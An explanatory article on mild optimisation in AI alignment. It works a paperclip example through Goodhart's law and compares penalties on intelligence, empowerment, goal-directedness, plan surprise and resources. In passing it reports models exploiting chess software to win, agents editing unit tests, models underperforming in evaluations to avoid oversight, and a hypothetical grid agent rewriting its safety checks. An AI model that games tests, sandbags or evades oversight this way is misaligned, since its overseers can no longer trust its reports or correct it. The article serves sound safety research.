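# Mild optimisation: can an AI system be made to try less hard without being made less capable?

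## What mild optimisation asks for

Mild optimisation means pursuing a goal only as hard as it takes to achieve it well enough, and then stopping. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Researchers worry about systems that search for the best possible way to meet an objective, because the highest-scoring option may be hugely wasteful or something the designers would never have accepted. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 paper by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists mild optimisation as one of eight open problems.

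"Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" illustrates the problem with two examples. In the first, an operator tells a powerful system to make as many paperclips as it can, and it unsurprisingly uses everything within reach. In the second, less obvious case, the operator asks for only 1,000 paperclips, but the system still uses every resource and trick it can find to make sure that it really made 1,000 and that its sensors had no faults.

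The reason is how the system scores its own success. After a first count it may be 95 per cent sure that the batch is complete. A second count makes it surer, a new sensor surer still, and a spare factory with its own sensors adds a little more. Each step raises the expected score, and the objective subtracts nothing for the extra effort, so stopping never scores higher than checking again. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of a chapter in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), gives the same argument for an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips, where limiting the quantity does not limit the effort. The argument assumes that certainty never quite reaches 100 per cent and that further effort does not itself lower the score. Designers can do little about the first assumption, and most proposals for mild optimisation target the second or change the rule by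 which the system chooses among plans.

As Taylor and colleagues put it, the designers wanted the system to "not try so hard". It should do enough to reach its goal pretty well and with pretty high probability, and its plans should be clever enough without being "maximally clever".

### Proxies, pressure and five plans

A proxy is the measurable objective that a system receives in place of what its designers want. In the paperclip case, the proxy is the reading on a counter, while the designers want paperclips made in a normal way and want to keep their factory. Reward hacking means scoring high on the proxy in a way the designers did not want. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process selects for options that score high on its objective. Choosing the best of a billion plans applies far more pressure than choosing the better of two. Optimisation pressure differs from capability, which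 is what a system can achieve when it tries.

A regulariser is a term that a designer adds to an objective to penalise some property of the solution other than failure at the task. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, write the general form of a machine-learning problem as

minimise E(f) + λΩ(f),

where E measures how badly a model f does on its training experience, Ω is the regulariser, and λ sets how much weight the regulariser carries. Engineers mostly use regularisers to stop a model from fitting the accidents of a limited set of training data. They often get a similar effect by ending training early, and Taylor and colleagues count this "early stopping" as a makeshift kind of mild optimisation, since a model that fits its training data too closely does worse on new data. The hope behind much of the later work is that some choice of Ω would do the same for a system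 that acts in the world.

To illustrate the terms, suppose a system must make 1,000 paperclips and can think of five plans.

| Plan | What the system does | Measured success | Hours | Probability under ordinary behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Runs the machine and counts once | 0.95 | 2 | 0.60 |
| B | Counts twice and replaces defects | 0.99 | 3 | 0.099 |
| C | Alters the counter and makes nothing | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.0009 |
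| D | Seizes more machines and sensors | 0.999999 | 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| E | Does nothing useful | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

Measured success, the proxy, is the probability that the counter and the sensors will show a complete batch. The last column gives the chance that someone with ordinary habits would follow each plan, and its entries add up to 1.

The designers want A or B. A maximiser considers only measured success, so it picks D, which adds one percentage point of certainty over B but uses 9,997 more hours, or more than thirteen months. If the designers rule out D, the maximiser picks C, which produces no paperclips.

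### Why harder selection can make things worse

Moving up the table by measured success improves the result from A to B, then loses everything from B to C. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it to control something. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) restates the law for AI, saying that optimisation amplifies slight differences between what people say they want and what they really want. It describes four mechanisms, taken from *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), and adds that they tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation power.

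The first case is regressional Goodhart. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get fairly good players, but not as good as their height suggested, because height and skill are only partly correlated. In the simplest model, the measured score is the true score plus random noise, so selecting for a high measured score partly selects for noise that raises the score. If true scores and noise both follow normal distributions with mean zero and equal spread, options that measure 4 have an average true score of 2. One remedy is to use Bayesian estimates to discount high scores in advance by the right amount, but Demski and Garrabrant warn that these estimates are often too hard to compute and can be trusted only if the prior assumptions reflect the world well.

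Causal Goodhart occurs at somewhat higher pressure, when someone acts on the proxy and the action breaks its link with the goal. People carry umbrellas when it rains, but carrying one does not bring rain. Manheim and Garrabrant describe an engineer who sites windmills using a model of wind speed. Enough windmills in one area change the wind, and the model stops being true. Here a moderate intervention can work better than an extreme one even though nobody misunderstood the starting conditions. The bluntest variety they describe is metric manipulation, which includes a teacher changing the grades, as well as Plan C.

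Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the system into conditions unlike any in which people have observed the proxy and the goal together. For example, a straight line may fit the available data well even though the true relation bends sharply outside their range. Plan D is another example. In ordinary factories, more certainty about a batch goes with more careful counting, but the plans that reach 0.999999 are of a different kind. Demski and Garrabrant find this form especially worrying because it may not show up under weak optimisation.

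Adversarial Goodhart, in which other agents manipulate the proxy for their own ends, appears last. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with a story they consider historically doubtful, in which colonial officials in India paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. The problem can also arise within a single AI system, because a search through a rich enough space of possible solutions will find some that are themselves strategies for fooling the searcher, though only once the search is powerful. The four forms appear only roughly in this order, but the order means that testing a proxy under light optimisation pressure reveals very little about how it will behave under heavy pressure.

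Less optimisation is not always better. In the normal-noise model above, the true score keeps rising with the measured score, only more slowly, so a designer who faced nothing worse should optimise hard and expect some disappointment. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. Over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal under their "weak" Goodhart's law and harmful under their "strong" one. Long tails make the harmful kind more likely, because the scores of the top-ranked options then consist mostly of error. Maier and colleagues add a benign case from later work, in which very good options are more common than very large errors and optimisation stays useful however far it is pushed.

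The case for mildness therefore depends on which regime a real task falls under, and the evidence on that is weaker than the theorems. Maier and colleagues argue that harm is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because human preferences have many dimensions that a proxy does not constrain, and errors can grow along any of them. This is a judgement about likelihood, since the proofs cover only particular families of probability distributions, and nobody can measure the tail of the error without being able to write down the true goal. Their claim that designers cannot locate the breaking point in advance is better supported.

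*The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts a study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) in which, as expected, the proxy score kept rising under harder optimisation while true performance peaked and then fell. The study measured "true" performance with a second, fixed model that stood in for human judgement, so the result applies to real human preferences only by inference.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make optimisation pressure an explicit quantity. Their agent starts from a set of uninformed policies, which are ways of acting chosen without knowledge of the environment or of the designers' preferences. It then picks a probability distribution P over policies to maximise

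λ × (expected proxy reward) − (KL divergence of P from the starting distribution),

where KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. With λ near zero the agent acts almost as it did at the start. As λ grows, the agent comes closer and closer to a pure maximiser.

Their results imply that a proxy that kept a fully maximising agent safe would have to carry an impractical amount of information about what the designers want. The main theorem makes the strong assumption that the agent can infer nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of any other. A second theorem relaxes this assumption, allowing the agent to generalise within clusters of similar outcomes but not between them.

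Between these extremes is what Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designers supply, some proxy and some positive λ will make the agent do better than it did at the start, provided that the starting policies are not all equally good in fact. The theorem gives no way to find that proxy and λ. λ limits how far the agent will move from its starting behaviour in pursuit of reward. Marklund and colleagues describe lowering it as constraining the agent's capabilities, but this is closer to making the agent milder than to making it less capable, because the expected reward in their formula draws on full knowledge of the environment at every setting. They also concede that most known examples of reward hacking have been harmless.

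### The 2016 question

Taylor and colleagues called mild optimisation "a wide-open field of study". As a first step, they suggested asking whether researchers can design a regulariser that "penalizes systems for displaying high intelligence (relative to some intelligence metric)" in a way that makes them "achieve the goal quickly and with few wasted resources", rather than merely act less cleverly. This combines three requirements, and a proposal can meet one while failing another.

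The first requirement is a penalty on displayed intelligence, meaning what the system does in the task at hand, not what it could do elsewhere. Setting such a penalty requires an intelligence measure, a formula that assigns a number to how intelligent a system is or how strongly it optimises. Such formulas existed in 2016, but the authors knew of nobody who had used one to restrain excessive optimisation, and they thought it unclear how to measure optimisation at all.

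The second requirement is that the system finish quickly and use few resources. This counts heavily against plan D, which uses 10,000 hours, while A and B still look reasonable. It doesn't count against plan C, which takes six minutes and is easily the fastest. The second requirement can also conflict with the first, because finding the way to do a job that takes the least time and resources can require a lot of intelligence.

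The third requirement rules out making a system less dangerous by making it worse at everything, which a designer can always do. A system that settles on plan E, for example, wastes nothing and threatens nobody. Taylor and colleagues point to computer games, whose developers often limit how many moves ahead the computer player can search, so that a human opponent has a chance. That works because the developers want a weaker opponent, but the paperclip designers want their 1,000 paperclips on time, and they want the same system to handle a harder order next week. Experiments could partly settle whether any regulariser can meet this requirement, and Taylor and colleagues proposed building test games with exploitable glitches.

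They considered the problem urgent because many AI systems of 2016 were mild optimisers only for lack of the resources and abilities to be anything else. Given the plans in the table, a maximiser too limited to think of C and D compares A, B and E and picks B, as its designers hoped. Nothing in its behaviour reveals that it is a maximiser. Once it can think of C and D, it picks D by the same rule.

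Taylor and colleagues did not expect this protection to last, because each gain in ability lengthens the list. Smarter systems are better at finding loopholes in training and testing, so a more capable system can be less likely to win the game in the sense its designers care about. For the same reason, they reject any safety method that depends on a system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy. Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulation tests. An agent that acted at random would struggle to get a single change accepted. A highly competent one could create a danger of catastrophic blackout by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which would reduce the count of outages, and then rewriting the simulator so that the tests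 still pass.

Real systems have since begun to find plans of type C. Maier and colleagues cite experiments in which reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were told to beat a chess program. Once the models inferred that they could not win by legal play, they often exploited flaws in the game's software to register a win. Marklund and colleagues mention reports of agents that modified unit tests, the small checks programmers write for their code, to improve their benchmark results.

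### Mildness and low impact

Designers who fear plan D might try to forbid its consequences directly, by penalising side effects. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the system the utility function

U = u − μR,

where u rewards the task, R penalises the system's impact on the world, and μ sets how much the penalty counts. This is a regulariser too, but it restrains a different thing. A low-impact system changes little in the world apart from its task. A mild system does not push very hard, and that includes not pushing very hard on its own penalty.

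Suppose an operator asks for one pink car. A system with a good impact measure will not repaint the whole street. But it may still maximise, and once the car is pink, the only way left to raise U is to shrink R. It therefore goes to great lengths to make a tiny impact slightly smaller. It might intercept the neighbours before they notice the new colour, because they would talk about it, and that would affect the world. Taylor and colleagues describe one such system that uses all its resources to keep bystanders from noticing it, and another that builds a house for its operator and then keeps the operator out, because living there would change the operator's life and so count as impact.

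Goodhart's law explains the trouble, because R is also a proxy. One measure that Armstrong and Levinstein propose compares the world with the system switched on to the world with it switched off, using millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. With so many quantities, it should be hard for the system to gain great power without disturbing some of them. They acknowledge that an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and set every quantity to any value it chose, but the measure is meant to catch the system before it gets that far. A system that put only moderate effort into reducing R would be less likely to find such a flaw.

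A mild optimiser can still have a large impact. If it is asked for one pink car, the easiest plan might be a single command to an automated paint shop that turns the entire depot pink. An operator would want the system to be both mild and low-impact, so that it produces one pink car with fairly little impact and doesn't keep searching for ways to reduce that impact further.

Armstrong and Levinstein also describe a practical difficulty that any adjustable penalty may share. The natural way to set μ is to start it so high that the system does nothing, then lower it until the system does something useful. But the designers do not know how wide the useful range is. They might lower μ a million times with no effect, then skip the useful range in the next step and cause dangerous behaviour.

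Researchers have tried four main ways of making a system mild. The first penalises intelligence itself, as measured by a formula. The second penalises the use of time, energy and computation. The third keeps the system near a trusted way of acting, either through a quantilizer, which chooses at random among the better ordinary actions, or through a penalty for departing from a reference model. The fourth, satisficing, defines what counts as enough. Researchers dispute whether a mild system stays mild once it can delegate its work or change itself, and whether mildness is anything more than weakness. The value of all four approaches depends on the answers.

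## Penalising intelligence itself

The most literal answer to the 2016 question is to penalise a system for being intelligent. If only a very intelligent system can find the plans that designers fear, the penalty makes those plans unattractive without anyone having to list them. A direct ban would require a list, which designers cannot write because they have not thought of the plans that should worry them most.

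Such plans can be far from anything a designer expects. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) mentions a case from evolutionary search, a method that breeds designs by trial and selection. A search for a circuit that would keep time produced a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby computer. Taylor and colleagues point out that people value learning systems partly because they find solutions no programmer would have thought of, and that the same ability lets them find exploits. A penalty on intelligence would grow along with this danger.

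The argument's weak point is its premise that exploits are clever, since some are simple. Amodei and colleagues also describe a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and closes its eyes. In the paperclip example, altering the counter takes six minutes. A penalty on intelligence stops such plans only if they score high on the chosen measure despite being simple.

The measure must also stay accurate when it is part of the objective. An agent that maximises its task score minus λ times its measured intelligence can gain by lowering the measurement, even if its actual intelligence stays the same. Taylor and colleagues named two candidate measures, universal intelligence and empowerment, but knew of nobody who had tried either for this purpose.

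### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that takes in an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, so a game of chess and a paperclip factory both count. Their measure of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The sum runs over all environments μ whose behaviour a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so each extra bit in that program halves the environment's weight. Legg and Hutter take this weighting from Occam's razor, the rule to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

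No algorithm can compute K, so nobody can calculate the penalty exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure only asymptotically computable, so estimates can approach the true value over time, but nobody can tell when they have reached it. Researchers also disagree about the weights. K depends on which reference machine runs the programs, and Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is biased unless its users restrict the choice of machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the focus on performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

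An exact value of Υ would still make a bad regulariser. Suppose the shortest description of the paperclip job takes 50 bits, which is surely too few for a real factory. The job then has a weight of 2^(−50), less than one part in a quadrillion. If the agent maximises its value at the job minus λΥ, its objective is

(1 − λ × 2^(−50)) × V(job) − λ × (weighted value in all other environments).

As long as λ is below 2^50, the first bracket is positive and the agent gains by doing the job as well as it can. Value in every other environment has a minus sign, so the agent also gains by failing everywhere else. Once λ passes 2^50, the bracket turns negative and the agent gains by failing at the job too. No value of λ favours moderate effort. The calculation assumes that the agent can recognise its job early enough to treat it differently from other environments, which a capable agent usually could.

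Legg and Hutter give a real example of this combination in Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. It played at the highest level but has a very low Υ because it could do nothing else. A simple program that keeps a table of its past actions and rewards scores higher. A penalty on Υ would therefore favour a system that pursues its own task without restraint but is useless at anything else.

Penalising intelligence might also favour systems that hide it. Legg and Hutter observe that an agent acting at random has the lowest score only among agents that are not trying to do badly. A player can score even lower by losing a game on purpose, but must know which moves lose. If designers estimated Υ from test results, the penalty would directly reward the system for failing the tests. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites recent work on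 models that already underperform during evaluations, arguably to avoid modification or oversight.

### Optimisation power in bits

Eight years before he co-wrote the 2016 paper, Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure that applies to a single achievement. It requires a preference ordering over outcomes and some way of measuring the size of the space of outcomes, which for a finite set can be a simple count. The measure is

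optimisation power = −log2 (share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved).

An agent that hits a one-in-a-million target has exerted about 20 bits.

We can apply this to the paperclip plans by ranking their outcomes by measured success and counting all five equally. Every outcome is at least as good as E's, so E counts as 0 bits. A counts as 0.32 bits, B as 0.74, C as 1.32 and D as 2.32. With a penalty of 0.01 per bit, B scores 0.983 and C scores 0.986, so the system chooses C and alters the counter. With a penalty of 0.05 per bit, it chooses B, which scores 0.953 against 0.933 for C.

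B wins only because the altered counter happens to show a higher reading than honest counting can reach. Suppose the agent alters the counter a little less, so that measured success is 0.99, the same as for B. The two outcomes then have the same rank and receive the same penalty at every penalty rate, but the dishonest route takes six minutes and the honest one takes three hours. Measuring the space of outcomes differently would not help, because the penalty depends only on how highly an outcome ranks, not on how the agent reaches it.

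Ranking outcomes by what the designers really want makes the problem worse. Altering the counter produces no paperclips, so that outcome moves to the bottom of the ranking and receives almost no penalty, while a complete batch of good paperclips receives the largest.

The measure also leaves out effort. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay complained that it ignores the number of trials, so a lucky first guess and a search through a billion options get the same score if they reach the same outcome. Yudkowsky had already told another reader that he was not trying to measure effort. In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), a forum discussion, one participant defended the measure by arguing that it already implicitly includes the use of resources such as processor cycles and memory. That is true only when using those resources affects the outcome. An agent with spare computing power could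 waste much of it checking a batch for the thousandth time, and neither the outcome nor the penalty would change much.

The number of bits also doesn't reflect how much is at stake. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a single switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and forcing it into the right position takes one bit. He also suggests measuring how improbably high a plan's expected utility is among all possible plans. This measure depends only on expected utility, so an honest plan and a dishonest one with equal expected utility get the same number of bits. He says nobody will be able to calculate exact values for most real problems, and he offers the measure as an ideal standard for judging practical methods.

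### Empowerment

Empowerment is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into its later observations. Amodei and colleagues define it in terms of the agent's potential future state:

empowerment = max I(A; S),

where A stands for the agent's possible actions, S for the state that follows, and I for mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one gives about the other. The maximum is over all the ways in which the agent could choose its actions. An agent with eight buttons that reliably lead to eight different results has 3 bits of empowerment. If all eight buttons lead to the same result, it has none. An agent locked in a small room has little empowerment, and an agent with a key has more.

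Researchers have mostly used empowerment as a reward, because agents that maximise it learn useful habits such as avoiding walls and picking up keys. Amodei and colleagues proposed penalising it instead, to keep an agent out of positions from which it could easily do damage. For example, a cleaning robot should not carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it has no plan to use the water there. A penalty on empowerment would count against plan D, since a system with more machines and sensors can steer events in more ways.

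They also explained why the penalty would not work as it stands. Empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls its surroundings, which can differ from how much harm it can do. A button that cuts the power to a million houses gives an agent at most one bit of empowerment. If a bystander writes down everything the agent does, 20 yes-or-no choices count as 20 bits, even though they change only what is in the notebook. The penalty also rewards destruction, because an agent can reduce its empowerment by smashing a vase that it could otherwise choose to break later. By the same logic, a paperclip system could wreck its spare machines as soon as it finished a batch, leaving it unable to fill a harder order next week.

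*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a later paper that introduced a set of small test environments, suggested repairing the idea by minimising only the irreversible or "destructive" part of empowerment. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) considered penalising reductions in empowerment compared with a baseline, and concluded that this would miss some side effects. Rewarding empowerment would instead encourage the agent to interfere with its surroundings. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also objects that the value of empowerment can jump when a designer slightly changes the horizon, the number of steps ahead that the calculation covers.

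The 2022 work instead proposes attainable utility preservation, which penalises changes in the agent's ability to optimise. Because the penalty applies to decreases as well as increases, the agent is no longer rewarded for wrecking its own machines. This is close to the 2016 suggestion because the regulariser refers to optimisation itself. But it only restrains changes in the agent's abilities, so an agent that keeps them constant can still use all of them on the thousandth check of a batch.

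### Measures of goal-directedness

Penalising a system for trying too hard would require a measure of how hard it pursues its goal. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes agency as a scale that runs from a thermostat through a chess engine to a human, but leaves open what increases along it. For now, he uses time horizon as a stand-in, meaning the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a system completes about half the time. Time horizon measures capability, so penalising it would reward a system for being less capable.

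MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, took a different approach, based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. Their measure is maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a given goal, they consider every level of success that an agent could have. At each level they construct the most random way of acting that reaches it, so as to assume nothing beyond the goal and the level of skill. They then take whichever of these models best predicts what the agent really does, and compare it with a model that treats all actions as equally likely:

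MEG = max (average log-probability under a goal-seeking model − average log-probability under uniform choice).

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and walks towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best goal-seeking model gives the mouse's moves an average log-probability of −0.50, and a coin toss gives −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69 and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because always avoiding it is as unlikely to happen by chance as always finding it.

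MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a grid of 40 squares where an agent must reach a goal without letting the wind push it over a cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, MEG fell towards zero. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the best policies scored lower, because many other policies now did well too. This is promising for mild optimisation, because a system would be penalised little for doing an easy job well. But this drop in score depended on knowing the goal. When the researchers searched for whichever goal best explained the behaviour, the score stayed high, because the best policy headed for the nearest goal squares and so appeared to be pursuing a narrower goal.

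MacDermott and colleagues did not use MEG as a penalty, but the mouse shows what would happen. Let finding the cheese be worth +1 and missing it −1, and let p be the probability that the mouse walks the right way. Its reward minus λ times MEG is highest at

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2/λ)).

With λ at 1.44, p is 0.8, so the mouse walks away from the cheese one time in five even though it can see it. The penalty makes the system add random errors, which Taylor and colleagues wanted to avoid. Random errors are not safe either, because a factory system choosing uniformly among all its possible actions could run a machine with its guard removed.

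A penalised agent would also have a way to avoid the penalty. MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG depends heavily on which variables the researchers choose to measure, so a system strongly directed at some other variable may receive a misleadingly low score. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a similar worry in its title. MEG may also be intractable to calculate for large systems.

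*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates effort from capability more directly. It defines goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities towards a given goal. The researchers inferred each model's capabilities from subtasks, then checked how fully the model used them in a larger task. They found that most models were not fully goal-directed. Mild optimisation needs this distinction between effort and capability, but penalising goal-directedness measured this way would reward a system for performing well in the subtasks and then underusing its abilities in the larger task, even when that task is hard enough to deserve full effort.

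Some newer assessments use graded descriptions instead of a formula. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and metrics, describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that rates how stably a system holds a purpose. A system that can restate its goal but is easy to redirect is rated level 1, and one that keeps its goal within a single context is rated level 2. A system could lower its rating by becoming easier to distract, which would also make it easier for an attacker to hijack.

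### Charging for the surprise of a plan

MEG compares an agent with uniform random choice. A designer could compare it with ordinary behaviour instead, and charge for each plan according to how rarely someone with ordinary habits would follow it. In information theory, as Levine explains, the surprise of an event is minus the logarithm of its probability. With p(plan) as the plan's ordinary probability, the system then maximises

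measured success − λ × (−log2 p(plan)).

Plan surprise is closely related to optimisation power, which Yudkowsky also interprets as the surprise of an observer who assumed nothing was optimising. His measure counts every outcome at least as good as the one achieved. A commenter objected that the probability of the actual event would be better evidence. Plan surprise uses that probability, but for the plan instead of its result.

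| Plan | Measured success | Ordinary probability | Surprise in bits | Score at 0.01 per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: counts once | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.943 |
| B: counts twice, replaces defects | 0.99 | 0.099 | 3.34 | 0.957 |
| C: alters the counter | 0.999 | 0.0009 | 10.12 | 0.898 |
| D: seizes machines and sensors | 0.999999 | 0.0001 | 13.29 | 0.867 |
| E: does nothing useful | 0 | 0.30 | 1.74 | −0.017 |

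B wins, and C no longer benefits from altering the counter more modestly. Even if C also reaches 0.99, its penalty is still 6.78 bits larger than B's, because people who want paperclips seldom tamper with the counter.

The penalty rate does not have to be exact. The system chooses B at any rate between about 0.0013 and 0.0154 per bit, a nearly twelvefold range. Above that range it chooses A, the most ordinary plan. As the rate falls below the range, it chooses C and then D. A designer who starts with a high rate and lowers it in small steps would therefore see two acceptable plans before a dangerous one. This is better than the case Armstrong and Levinstein feared, where the system does nothing until the rate is suddenly too low, but it depends on ordinary people usually doing the job.

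All the protection comes from the base distribution, the column of ordinary probabilities. If each of the five plans had a probability of 0.2, each would receive a penalty of 2.32 bits and D would win again. The formula does not measure cleverness. Altering a counter is crude and seizing machines is brute force, but the formula penalises both heavily, only because they are rare. That solves the problem of simple exploits, provided that the designers have a distribution in which exploits are rare.

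*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of proposed measures, also starts from a default distribution over what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some default action. Yudkowsky makes the related point that people give little credit for solutions that seem obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee could never find them. The choice of default distribution likewise determines which solutions count as obvious and therefore as needing little optimisation.

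The drawback is that this method penalises a rare good idea as much as an equally rare bad one. Suppose one worker in ten thousand would notice that a bent guide causes most of the defects and straighten it, which takes an hour and raises measured success to 0.9999. This plan's penalty is 13.29 bits, the same as for seizing more machines, and its score of 0.867 is lower than B's. The penalty doesn't rule out unusual ideas. If the best ordinary plan had only a 1 per cent chance of success, a one-in-a-billion idea with a 90 per cent chance would incur a penalty of about 30 bits and still win easily. But success is worth at most 1, so at this rate no plan can make up for a penalty of more than 100 bits.

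That ceiling causes trouble in long tasks. If the system does what nine out of ten people would do at each step of a 1,000-step job, its total surprise is about 152 bits. The penalty then exceeds the value of the job, even though the system did nothing odd. Cutting the rate to 0.001 per bit makes the long job worthwhile again, but at that rate the system in the table alters the counter.

The result also depends on how finely the designers divide the plans. If they split A and B into 1,000 equally likely variants each, according to which paperclip the machine handles first, every variant receives a penalty nearly 10 bits larger than that of the undivided plan. If they also leave "alters the counter" as a single entry, C wins. A usable base distribution has to describe honest and dishonest plans at the same level of detail, and there is no agreed way to do this for open-ended tasks.

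A system could also change which plans count as ordinary. Suppose the designers keep updating the probabilities from recent factory records, which include the system's own actions. If plan D comes to appear in one case out of ten, its surprise falls from 13.29 bits to 3.32, and its score rises to 0.967, higher than B's. This is causal Goodhart, with the base distribution as the proxy. Designers can prevent it by fixing the distribution in advance, but then every later improvement in ordinary practice counts as a surprise.

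### How far each penalty answers the 2016 question

Against the three requirements of the 2016 question, the five penalties compare as follows.

| Measure | Charges for intelligence shown in the task | Favours quick and frugal plans | Keeps the system capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | No, it covers ability in all environments | No | No, the agent gains by failing at other tasks |
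| Optimisation power | Only in the form of success | No | Partly, though better results cost more |
| Empowerment | No, it covers available influence | Partly, since seizing machines costs more | No, the agent gains by giving up tools |
| MEG | Yes, in small models with a known goal | No | No, the agent adds random errors |
| Plan surprise | Only as departure from ordinary plans | Only if ordinary plans are frugal | Partly, though rare good ideas cost more |

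Plan surprise comes closest, but it measures how unusual a plan is, not how clever it is. Averaged over many choices, it is also closely related to the KL penalties that developers use to keep a trained model near a reference model.

The formula's weakest point is that it can favour wasteful plans. Suppose that two-thirds of the people who follow plan B take six hours over it and the rest take three. The slow version takes 3.92 bits and the quick one 4.92, so the slow version scores 0.951 and the quick one 0.941. The formula doesn't otherwise distinguish them, so the system spends six hours on a job it could have finished in three.

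## Penalising time, energy and computation

A charge for hours would stop the system from spending six hours on a three-hour job. If it loses 0.01 for every hour it uses, the slow version of plan B scores 0.93 and the quick one 0.96, however many people happen to work slowly. This is a resource penalty, a regulariser that charges for the time, energy, computation or materials that a system uses. It needs no measure of intelligence and no record of ordinary behaviour, only a meter and a price. The system maximises

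measured success − λ × (resources used),

where λ is the price of one unit. At 0.01 per hour, the five paperclip plans score as follows.

| Plan | Measured success | Hours | Charge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: counts once | 0.95 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| B: counts twice, replaces defects | 0.99 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| C: alters the counter | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.998 |
| D: seizes machines and sensors | 0.999999 | 10,000 | 100 | −99.0 |
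| E: does nothing useful | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty rules out D by a huge margin, but the system then chooses C and alters the counter. No other penalty per hour would make it choose A or B, because C is faster than both and produces a higher reading. C beats every other plan at penalties from about one ten-millionth per hour to almost 10 per hour. Below that range the system chooses D, and above it the system does nothing.

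If the designers had some other way to rule out C, the penalty would work very well. The system would choose B at any penalty between about one millionth and 0.04 per hour, and A from there up to 0.475. A designer who started with a high penalty and lowered it in small steps would see the system choose A and then B, both acceptable, and would have to cut the penalty about another 40,000-fold before it chose D.

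Pretending to do a job usually takes less time than doing it, so a penalty on time favours C. C scores 0.009 higher than B without the penalty and 0.038 higher with it. The penalty can even cause cheating that would not otherwise have happened. If a clumsily altered counter gives a measured success of only 0.98, a system with no time penalty prefers B, which scores 0.99. With a penalty of 0.01 per hour, B scores 0.96 and the clumsy cheat scores 0.979, so the system cheats.

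A system can also pursue low resource use too hard, just as the system that paints one car pink does with low impact. The meter is a proxy, and the system can manipulate it just as it can manipulate the paperclip counter. A version of D that also stops the clock incurs no penalty and scores 0.999999, more than any other plan. Even an accurate clock can measure the wrong thing. If the system seizes 10,000 machines and runs them all at once for one hour, a wall clock shows one hour and the plan scores 0.99, which is better than B. Designers can count machine-hours instead, but the system will then favour whatever resources the penalty omits, such as the time of an operator whom it asks to count the paperclips by hand.

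### Acting and thinking

A system uses resources to act, which in a factory means machine time, wire and electricity. It also uses them to think, which means searching for plans, simulating their results and checking them. Penalising one use can increase the other.

If the designers penalise only machine time, the system may run 1,000 hours of computation to find a schedule that saves three minutes in the factory, because the saving is worth 0.0005 and the computation carries no penalty. A penalty intended to moderate the system would then lead to a very intense search. If they penalise only computation, the system may cut thousands of pieces of wire to find the right length by trial, because calculating it would take more computation. Plan D would also become attractive again, since ordering more machines takes little computation.

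Penalising both avoids these distortions if the penalties are set correctly, but a designer may be unable to adjust them separately. Kinniment (2022), in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, expects that any practical penalty on deliberation would also apply to the computation needed to carry out a plan, so it would make the system search less and also push it towards plans that are simple to execute. If a large penalty is needed to make the search mild enough, it may also rule out the plans that do the job properly.

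### Why a limited goal still needs a charge

Bounding the utility function, so that it cannot exceed some maximum, does not remove the need for a penalty. The system told to make only 1,000 paperclips had a bounded utility function, and it still kept checking the batch.

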